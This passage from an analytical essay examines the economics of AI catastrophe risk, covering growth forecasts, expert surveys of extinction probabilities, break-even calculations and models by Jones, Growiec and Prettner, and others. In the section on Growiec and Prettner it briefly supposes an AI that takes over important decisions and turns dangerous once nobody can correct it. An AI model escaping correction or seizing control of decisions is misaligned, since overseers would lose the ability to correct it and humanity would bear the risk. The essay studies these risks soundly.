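Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of 2.5 percent, compared with the 2.0 percent typical of official and private medium-run forecasts. The experts expect about 4 percent if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their long-run forecasts differ mostly because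 they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will arrive, so faster technical progress alone may not make their forecasts converge.

The table shows how much higher output would be after twenty years under each of the two survey forecasts than with growth of 2 percent.

| Forecast | Gain after twenty years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate, if the effect lasts a second decade | 1.4 percent |
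| An extra 0.5 points of business productivity growth a year | 10 percent |
| Median survey forecast | 10 percent |
| Survey forecast for rapid AI progress | 47 percent |
| Agents instead of tools, median simulation | about 65 percent |

The survey forecasts can account for disasters, but their median reflects almost none of that risk. Even if every respondent saw a 5 percent chance of economic collapse, the median growth forecast would barely change.

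### When output rises and most people lose

Average output can also hide a bad outcome that occurs while the economy grows. In Dynan and colleagues' fourth scenario, GDP grows faster than in any of the others, but all of the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population.

A more extreme example shows how misleading the average can be. Suppose everyone consumes 1 today. AI raises total consumption by 20 percent, but consumption falls to 0.5 for nine people in ten and rises to 7.5 for the tenth. For someone who doesn't know which group they will be in, this is an ordinary gamble. With γ at 2, the expected value of 1/c is 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/7.5 = 1.81, so the certainty equivalent is 1/1.81 = 0.55, which is 45 percent below today's consumption.

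In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how concentration could go much further than in the fiscal scenarios. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies absorb large parts of the economy, such as energy and logistics, and gain the power to punish a country or a competitor by cutting off access. Once production and military strength no longer depend on large populations, the elite has less reason to pay for schools or support a basic income. People may also invest less in skills when they expect machines to outperform them, so human productivity collapses.

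Carvalho calls this a tail risk and gives no probability for it. He thinks GDP could also shrink dramatically, so high output would not necessarily hide the widespread poverty. But output could rise for years while ownership becomes more concentrated, and those years would count as a success in an assessment based on GDP. The surveys below mostly cover deaths or a loss of human control, so a version of this outcome in which people survive in poverty might not show up in either kind of forecast.

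### How likely is a catastrophe?

The best-known estimates come from AI Impacts, a research organization that has surveyed AI researchers four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, so the median answer reached 10 percent under some wordings but not others. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4 percent for the next 100 years.

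About 68 percent of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 percent of that group gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Asking them only for the most likely outcome would not have revealed this concern.

In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, AI Impacts asked about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to the Czech news site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered. Their mean estimate was 18 percent and the median 10 percent, which indicates that a minority gave very high probabilities.

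The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May and June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 percent of the world's population dies within five years. The experts answered once for a world in which AI remains an assistant to human workers and once for a world in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Their median probabilities were:

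| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

The institute describes the effect of rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent.

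The panel considered smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent, and members of the public said 35 percent. Many respondents expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, defines catastrophic as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The finding is less alarming than it seems at first, because the financial threshold of $100 billion is less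 than 0.1 percent of the world's annual output.

The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. If MIT's 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. The institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance of a major harm event by 2050 and, if one occurs, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Together these imply about a 15 percent chance by 2031, even though an event with 50 deaths would qualify. The MIT categories overlap and include intangible harm, which may explain part of the gap.

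Public debate focuses on individuals' estimates, often called P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures ranging from less than 0.01 percent, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent.

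Economists have been more concerned with other dangers. *AI Risks* (2026), a column by Duncan Weldon for the University of Chicago's Clark Center, which polls economists, mentions P(doom) and then turns to overvalued shares and the concentration of investment in AI. Weldon adds that cynics can see why AI companies might exaggerate their technology's power shortly before selling shares to the public.

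### Could interest rates reveal what investors believe?

Market prices are attractive as a check on surveys because investors lose money when they are wrong. In the standard textbook model, the real interest rate r follows from how impatient people are (ρ), how fast they expect consumption to grow (x), and the annual chance that everyone dies (m):

r = ρ + γx + m

People save less if they expect to be much richer later or to die before then. Both beliefs raise interest rates, so economists cannot tell from a high rate which one investors hold.

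Under the formula, a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, is about 0.14 percent a year and would raise the interest rate by only about 0.14 percentage points. Ordinary changes in inflation expectations or government borrowing could easily hide an effect that small. Hubinger's 10 percent within a decade would add about one percentage point. With γ at 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth would add two.

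If people expect to survive a collapse, they save more to prepare for it, which pushes interest rates down. The link between growth and interest rates is also uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that rates would rise by roughly as much as productivity growth, while Dynan and colleagues point out that foreign capital could hold them down. Low interest rates are therefore some evidence against widespread expectations of explosive growth, but they provide very little evidence about a catastrophe with a probability of a few percent spread over a century.

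### The break-even probability

The two inputs fit into a general version of the earlier gamble with a 3 percent gain. AI either raises consumption permanently by a share g or, with probability p, cuts it permanently by a share L. Someone who cares only about average consumption breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − p) × g = p × L, so p = g / (g + L)

For a gain of 1 percent and a loss of 90 percent, this is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1 percent.

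With γ at 2, people break even when the expected value of 1/c is the same as without AI. If consumption today is 1, this means

(1 − p)/(1 + g) + p/(1 − L) = 1

and therefore

p = (1 − L) × g / (g + L)

This is the first formula multiplied by the share of consumption that survives the catastrophe. A 90 percent loss leaves a tenth of consumption, so the break-even probability falls to 0.11 percent, a tenth of its earlier value. The other entries in the table use the same method and also assume a 90 percent loss.

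| Permanent gain | Judged by average consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.1 percent | 0.43 percent | 0.11 percent | 0.02 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 4.0 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.18 percent |
| 20 percent | 18 percent | 7.3 percent | 1.8 percent | 0.31 percent |
| 50 percent | 36 percent | 15 percent | 3.6 percent | 0.56 percent |
| 200 percent | 69 percent | 32 percent | 6.9 percent | 0.89 percent |

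Larger gains justify accepting a higher probability of catastrophe, but only up to a limit. With γ at 2, the break-even probability cannot exceed the share of consumption that survives, which is 10 percent here. With γ at 3, the limit is 1 percent. For extinction, it is zero unless the assessor puts a finite value on life.

For a 20 percent gain with γ at 2, the break-even probability would rise from 1.8 percent to 14 percent if the catastrophe halved consumption instead of cutting it by 90 percent.

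Rapid AI progress offers the best chance to compare a gain with a risk, because two groups of experts have assessed very similar scenarios. Growth of 4 percent a year instead of 2 makes the economy 47 percent larger after twenty years. For that gain, the break-even probability of catastrophe is 3.4 percent if γ is 2 and 14 percent if γ is 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent with slow progress and 5 percent with rapid progress, an increase of four percentage points. The added risk is therefore slightly too high to justify the gain if γ is 2, but well below the break-even level if γ is 1.

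This comparison probably makes AI look worse than it should. The experts estimated the probability that more than 10 percent of people die, and many such disasters would leave the survivors with far more than a tenth of today's consumption. The chance of a 90 percent collapse in consumption is therefore probably below 5 percent, but how far below cannot be determined from the survey. In the table, the gain and the loss also start at the same time. If the loss comes decades after the gain, people enjoy the benefits first and the break-even probability rises.

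Sytsma estimates that giving up AI agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. If the discount rate is two percentage points above the growth rate, all future GDP is worth 50 times this year's, and a permanent 90 percent loss costs 45 times this year's GDP. Avoiding an added risk of such a loss of about 3 to 6 percent would then justify the restriction. Including gains after 2045 would raise this range, while including any special aversion to a collapse would lower it.

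### Can the estimates bear this weight?

Nobody can check a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe as an insurer can check a 1 percent chance of a house burning down, by looking at thousands of houses. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also holds a PhD in microbiology, doubts that designing a deadly virus would be enough to cause extinction. He argues that making the virus requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that one mistake can ruin the process. His objection lowers the probability of that route to extinction but can't be used to estimate the probability of the others.

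Small changes in the wording of a survey question can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform humans at every task and when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The two events sound almost identical, but the AI researchers they surveyed gave a 50 percent chance of the first by 2047 and of the second only by 2116. Because these answers differ by 69 years on a question about the researchers' own field, their answers about extinction should be given wide margins of error.

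People who report the results can add errors. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been rapid. It first reported the answer, 23 percent, as the probability of rapid progress, an error that commenters on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out and the institute later corrected. The summary above the L.A. Times article says that researchers fear extinction "this decade", but Hubinger wrote of the next ten years. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the government minister Andrew Leigh defines extinction as the complete loss of the species and cites the philosopher Toby Ord's odds of 1 in 6 for the coming century. But Ord's estimate covers all existential risks, including permanent collapses with survivors.

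Some polls do not produce a probability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30 percent found this very plausible and 33 percent somewhat plausible. A person can call an outcome "very plausible" whether they think its probability is 5 percent or 60 percent, so these answers cannot be used in the break-even calculation.

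Estimates of catastrophic risk also depend on who gives them. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey responded, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics underrate the surveys because earlier reports described the methods too briefly, and Grace and colleagues tested for participation bias in the 2023 survey. Interviews with insiders are much weaker evidence. The nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about one half. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found them through its own contacts and concedes that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

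Forecasters' record on AI is another reason for caution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33 percent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that level soon after the survey closed. The same experts consider a catastrophe more likely if progress is rapid, so any of them who underestimate the speed of progress probably also underestimate the overall risk by their own standards. The programming forecast doesn't show that they underestimate catastrophes, however.

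There is still a good case for using the estimates. Leaving catastrophe out of an assessment because its probability is unknown means treating that probability as zero, which hardly any of the experts surveyed would defend. A break-even test also requires only enough information to judge whether the probability is above or below a threshold.

Such a test can tolerate a large error from the survey's low response rate. If everyone who ignored the latest AI Impacts survey had put the chance of catastrophe at zero, the mean would fall from 18 percent among respondents to about 1.8 percent among everyone contacted. That still equals the break-even probability for a 20 percent gain with γ at 2, even though the survey asked about outcomes worse than a 90 percent fall in consumption. The calculation corrects only for people who did not answer, not for the possibility that the whole profession is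 wrong.

How useful the estimates are therefore depends on the size of the gain. If AI raises consumption by only 1 percent, as Acemoglu forecasts, the break-even probability with γ at 2 is 0.11 percent. Even if progress is slow, the institute's experts put the chance of their catastrophe by 2050 at nine times that level, so the gamble looks bad unless fewer than about one in nine of those catastrophes would be as severe as a 90 percent collapse. For a 50 percent gain and the same γ, the break-even probability is 3.6 percent, which lies between the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress. Better probability estimates could then change the decision. So could a different value of γ, because the break-even probability falls from 15 percent to 0.56 percent as γ rises from 1 to 3.

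## How much extinction risk would a growth model accept for faster growth?

When γ is 1 or more, the break-even probability for extinction is zero unless economists put a finite value on being alive. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), using two small models in which a catastrophe means human extinction. He first circulated the models in a 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

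### When to switch the AI off

In the simpler model, society can run an advanced AI for T years and then switch it off. Each year of AI raises consumption by a share g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If today's consumption is 1, the survivors end up with c = e^(gT) and keep that level forever. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT). Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, so T measures how heavily society uses the AI. He sets the utility of being dead at zero, which makes expected welfare proportional to

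e^(−δT) × u(c)

One more year of AI costs society a share δ of everything it has, or δ × u(c). It also adds g × c units of consumption, each worth the marginal utility u′(c). Society should continue as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and stop when the two are equal:

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Population size and the discount rate cancel because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

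Jones calculates v from the value of a statistical life. If Americans value a 40-year-old's life at $10 million and that person has 40 years left, each year is worth $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

This is enough to decide whether to switch the AI on. With g at 10 percent, the ratio g/δ exceeds 6 only if δ is below 1.67 percent a year. If δ is 2 percent, the ratio is 5 and society should never switch the AI on, whatever its γ. Jones says he made up his two values of δ, 1 and 2 percent, for illustration. The median expert gave a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2050 under rapid progress, which is only about 0.2 percent a year, and most such catastrophes would fall short of extinction.

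If δ is 1 percent, society runs the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on γ. Jones uses the standard utility function plus a constant ū, which makes life preferable to death:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

He picks ū so that v is 6 at today's consumption.

- With γ = 1, v = 6 + ln c. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means that consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years. The chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so society accepts a one-in-three risk of extinction.
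- With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1. It reaches 10 when c = 11/7, a rise of 57 percent. This takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is about 4 percent.
- With γ = 3, v = 6.5c² − 0.5. Consumption rises by 27 percent in 2.4 years, and the total risk is about 2 percent.

For comparison, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

Even with γ at 1, the one-in-three gamble offers only a modest gain. Utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the 67 percent chance of survival brings expected utility down to 6.7. The log case also implies, oddly, that if engineers made the AI ten times safer, with δ at 0.1 percent, society should run it for 940 years and accept a total risk of 61 percent. With γ at 2, the total accepted risk never exceeds about 5.4 percent, for any combination of g and δ. These results are a good reason to take the cautious cases more seriously than the log case.

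### If the economy grows anyway

This model assumes that the economy doesn't grow without AI, so it attributes all growth to AI. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* instead assumes that consumption grows by 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads both growth and risk over time.

For an AI with 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the best running time falls from 37 to 15 years when γ is very slightly above 1, and the total risk falls from 31 to 14 percent. Both fall because the AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth and because extinction would destroy a future richer than the present. With γ at 2, the same AI is no longer worth starting at any discount rate below 7 percent, whereas Jones's best running time was 4.5 years. Houlden finds smaller effects when AI-driven growth is so fast that an extra 2 percent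 growth afterwards makes little difference.

He also asks whether society should wait before starting. In his calculations, a six-month pause that cuts the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent raises welfare by 3.27 percent in the best case. In other cases it lowers welfare slightly, because people get the benefits of growth later.

In a further exercise, the annual risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting, and society chooses how long to pause. In his original results, pausing was optimal mainly when γ or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had produced choices that were better than close alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, pausing is optimal in more cases.

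In one example, AI raises growth to 30 percent, γ is 2, the discount rate is 2 percent, and the extinction risk starts at 1 percent and falls by about 10 percent a year. Starting immediately raises expected welfare by 1.2 percent over never starting, while waiting 20 years first raises it by 2.1 percent. The gain from waiting depends on the risk falling during the pause, which Houlden notes is unlikely without investment in safety.

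### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

With γ at 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c. It is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. People who otherwise expected to stay at today's level forever would accept up to a 14 percent risk of extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, because an 86 percent chance of 7 is worth about as much as a certain 6.

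Jones's second model includes ordinary growth, births and deaths. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Society chooses once between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the highest risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

For γ = 2, and leaving out population size, welfare is

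W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

Here r is the effective discount rate, which equals impatience minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Jones sets impatience minus the birth rate at 1 percent, and adding the death rate of 1 percent makes r 2 percent. Without AI, W is 350 − 25 = 325. With growth of 10 percent, W is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. Adoption is worthwhile if the chance of survival exceeds 325/341.7, so the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. With infinite consumption, W is 350, and the limit rises only to 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 percent.

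| Highest acceptable one-time risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35 percent | 4.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Infinite consumption | 93 percent | 7.1 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 10 percent growth, half the death rate | 57 percent | 29 percent | 26.5 percent |
| Infinite consumption, half the death rate | 95 percent | 30 percent | 27 percent |

When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper bound, so society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which seems reasonable.

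The ceiling on utility is also open to question. Houlden relays an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that new products change what money can buy. An infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine, so the most utility that wealth can provide has probably risen since then and may rise again. If AI's inventions raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1 to 19 percent.

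### Longer lives

The lower half of the table covers the case where AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With γ at 2, the effective discount rate falls from 2 to 1.5 percent and W rises to 467 − 9 = 458. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent. Jones describes the jump as "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more" in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

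Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but an extra year of life is worth about as much as the year before it. Jones says that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since both are chances of dying. Nearly all of the increase in acceptable extinction risk comes from medicine. In the model, an AI that halved the death rate without raising growth would justify a risk of 26 percent. Even a one-tenth cut in the death rate, together with 10 percent growth, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 9.7 percent.

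These figures rest on the assumption that all the medical progress comes from AI. If ordinary research would halve the death rate anyway, the acceptable risk with γ at 2 drops back to 4.3 percent. The acceptable risk therefore depends on how many of the cures require the dangerous system. Jones's examples of what AI already contributes, protein folding and drug discovery, come from systems that existed in 2023, which suggests that at least some of the benefit is available without the larger risk. In his model, the whole improvement also arrives on the day of adoption, whereas real treatments would take years to develop and test.

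### What is a year of life worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a far stricter conclusion with a similar method. They compare a world that grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over the important decisions. In their main case, where growth rises to 30 percent under AI, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 percent, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. With γ at 2, the limit falls to about 1 in 87,000.

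The difference from Jones comes mostly from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, below which people die, and set utility to zero at that level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million, compared with six years of consumption in Jones's model. Using Jones's value of life while keeping their growth rates, γ and discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

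Weitzman argued that humanity's survival is worth much more than the sum of what individuals would pay to avoid small risks. That is a separate claim, and it needs a better basis than a subsistence level of a dollar a year, so I would give Growiec and Prettner's exact limits little weight.

Their other scenarios are more useful, because Jones assumes extinction happens at adoption or never. An AI might start out with goals that suit people and turn dangerous later, when nobody can correct it. In the main case, with an immediate risk of 0.003 percent, society should accept up to a 1.2 percent chance of extinction 50 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, society should never adopt the AI.

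They also calculate how late certain extinction would have to come for 30 percent growth to be worth it. The answer is at least 196 years after the takeover, but only 63 years with Jones's value of life, which is within the lifetime of many people alive today. Discounting produces this strange result. At 3 percent a year, well-being 63 years from now counts for 15 percent as much as well-being today, so the loss of everything after that date appears small.

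### Future generations

In Jones's second model, lower discounting makes society more careful as long as AI leaves the death rate unchanged. When he lowers the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, with γ at 2, the extinction risk society would accept for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. As the rate approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because an almost endless future is then at stake and wealth can improve each year of it by only a limited amount.

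But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. With so little discounting, the additional people dominate the calculation.

Jones argues that permanent population growth is not essential to the result. In a second example, the number of births per year is constant and AI doubles the length of people's lives, which doubles the population. A planner who does not discount the future would then accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction. That is still enormous, but the drop from 91 percent means that the assumption about population matters more than he suggests. Both figures also depend on counting a larger population as a gain. A planner who cared only about the average well-being of those alive at each date would see no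 benefit in the second example and would accept no risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people who already exist and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to develop highly capable AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. So planners can favour a large gamble whether they give future people great weight or none, provided that AI lengthens lives.

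### Is standing still safe?

In all these models, rejecting AI reduces growth but never causes extinction. Aschenbrenner and Trammell dispute this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), arguing that if dangerous technologies already exist, a society that stops developing remains exposed to them.

Suppose a society faces an extinction risk of 0.5 percent a year until its technology is twice as advanced. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, doubling takes about 69 years and the total risk is 29 percent. At 2 percent a year, it takes 35 years and the total risk is 16 percent. Faster development can therefore lower the total risk even if it raises the annual risk.

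Growth also leads people to give up a larger share of output to reduce the risk, because as they get richer, additional consumption is worth less to them and survival is worth more. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call the resulting pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. The annual risk rises with technology, peaks and then declines, and faster growth makes the decline come sooner. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives the abstract of a newer version of the paper, in which the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

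The argument can fail in several ways. Aschenbrenner, in an early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, concedes that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research quickly becomes less productive. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of that version, objects that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous weapons however rich they are. In the later version, from 2024, sufficiently bad policy, or an acceleration that itself adds enough risk, would reverse the result. This last exception matters most for AI because the 2024 paper studies a speed-up of technology in general, while the worry about AI is that the technology speeding up growth also creates the danger.

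Suppose we add to Jones's second model a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which AI would remove. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 percent, the acceptable one-time risk from AI then rises from 4.9 to 9.6 percent. Growiec and Prettner would consider this background risk, which implies an expected survival time of 1,000 years, too high. They think humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by one or two orders of magnitude. They add that AI could increase the background risk, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

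### Who bears the risk, and who decides?

Jones uses the American average value of life for everybody, but the value of a year of life rises with consumption. With γ at 2 and an AI that brings 10 percent growth, someone with average consumption would start the AI only if the annual extinction risk were below 1.7 percent. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption and would accept up to 4 percent. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 times their annual consumption and would accept up to 0.8 percent.

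Poorer countries might therefore be the most willing to accept the risk, as SIEPR reports. But this conclusion assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the gains, a poor person bears the full risk of extinction for little extra consumption. Someone who would neither consume more nor live longer has no reason to accept any risk.

Individual choices may also be a poor guide to what humanity should accept. In Jones's models, the certain death of 10 percent of the population is as bad as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones notes that many people see the two differently, which would justify lower limits on acceptable extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for the difference, which is that a population can replace members who die only if others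 survive.

The people who decide may also have unusual preferences. Growiec and Prettner expect the choice to fall to a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest an exceptional tolerance for risk and who may feel that their rivals force them to act. In Jones's first model, with growth of 10 percent and an annual risk of 1 percent, an executive with a γ of 1 would keep the AI running for more than 35 years after a public with a γ of 2 wanted it switched off. Those extra years would carry a 30 percent risk of extinction.

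## How much should be spent on reducing the risk, and when is it better to wait?

The growth models in the previous section treat the danger of AI as given. But people can pay to reduce it, or delay the technology until they know more about it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that advanced AI will arrive in any case and asks how much Americans should spend to lower the chance that it causes human extinction. His main results count only the lives of people alive today.

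He starts from the value US agencies place on a statistical life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head (about $85,000). The amount is large because avoiding death preserves all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per head.

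Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans cut back their activity so much that the country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would give up 28 percent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44 percent.

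The comparison is loose. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on his paper, adds that people who stayed home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone else too, so it has less reason to pay. The pandemic was also short, and the same total spread over ten years would be only 0.4 percent of GDP a year.

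### Jones's rule for spending

In the model, people divide their income between consumption c and safety spending x during one period, which lasts ten years in the baseline. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability δ(x), which falls as spending rises. If it survives, people enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth W in utility. At the best level of spending, one more dollar of consumption is worth as much as the risk that the dollar could remove:

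u′(c) = −δ′(x) × W

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) gives a rule for s, the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is the ratio of spending to consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life, W / (c × u′(c)), is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

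Jones calculates a lower bound by assuming an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so people should spend at least about 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk.

The full model also needs a curve that relates spending to risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent without any spending, and unlimited spending could remove half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of this removable risk, leaving 0.75 percent. With γ at 2, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

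The best share to spend falls to 8.3 percent if the initial risk is only 0.5 percent. It is 5.9 percent if safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5 percent if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

Jones then runs the model 10 million times with randomly chosen inputs. The initial risk varies between 0 and 2 percent, the share of that risk that can be removed between 0 and 100 percent, and the value of life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It is at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent.

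Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar yields less than a dollar of benefit. Jones approximates this condition by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's output would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the length of the period in years (10), and the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, in years of output (0.6). If the product is below 1, society should spend nothing. The baseline product is 3, but it falls below 1 if spending is five times less effective or if the initial risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

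### How much risk does a dollar remove?

The baseline result conflicts with the calculation Jones starts from, in which completely removing a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person. The baseline spending of 15.8 percent of $85,000 a year for ten years costs $134,000 per person and removes only a third of the risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The spending share applies to each of ten years, but the model measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it counts the whole benefit and only a tenth of the cost. The table puts cost and benefit on the same scale. In the table, a life saved at the end of the period is worth about 122 years of output, because people are ten years older by then and Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year.

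| Case | Jones's share of GDP per year | Total cost over ten years | Risk removed | Value of the removed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 percent | 1.6 years of output | 0.33 points | 0.41 years of output |
| Half the initial risk | 8.3 percent | 0.8 years | 0.11 points | 0.13 years |
| Twice the initial risk | 23.2 percent | 2.3 years | 0.80 points | 0.98 years |
| More effective spending | 12.5 percent | 1.3 years | 0.43 points | 0.53 years |

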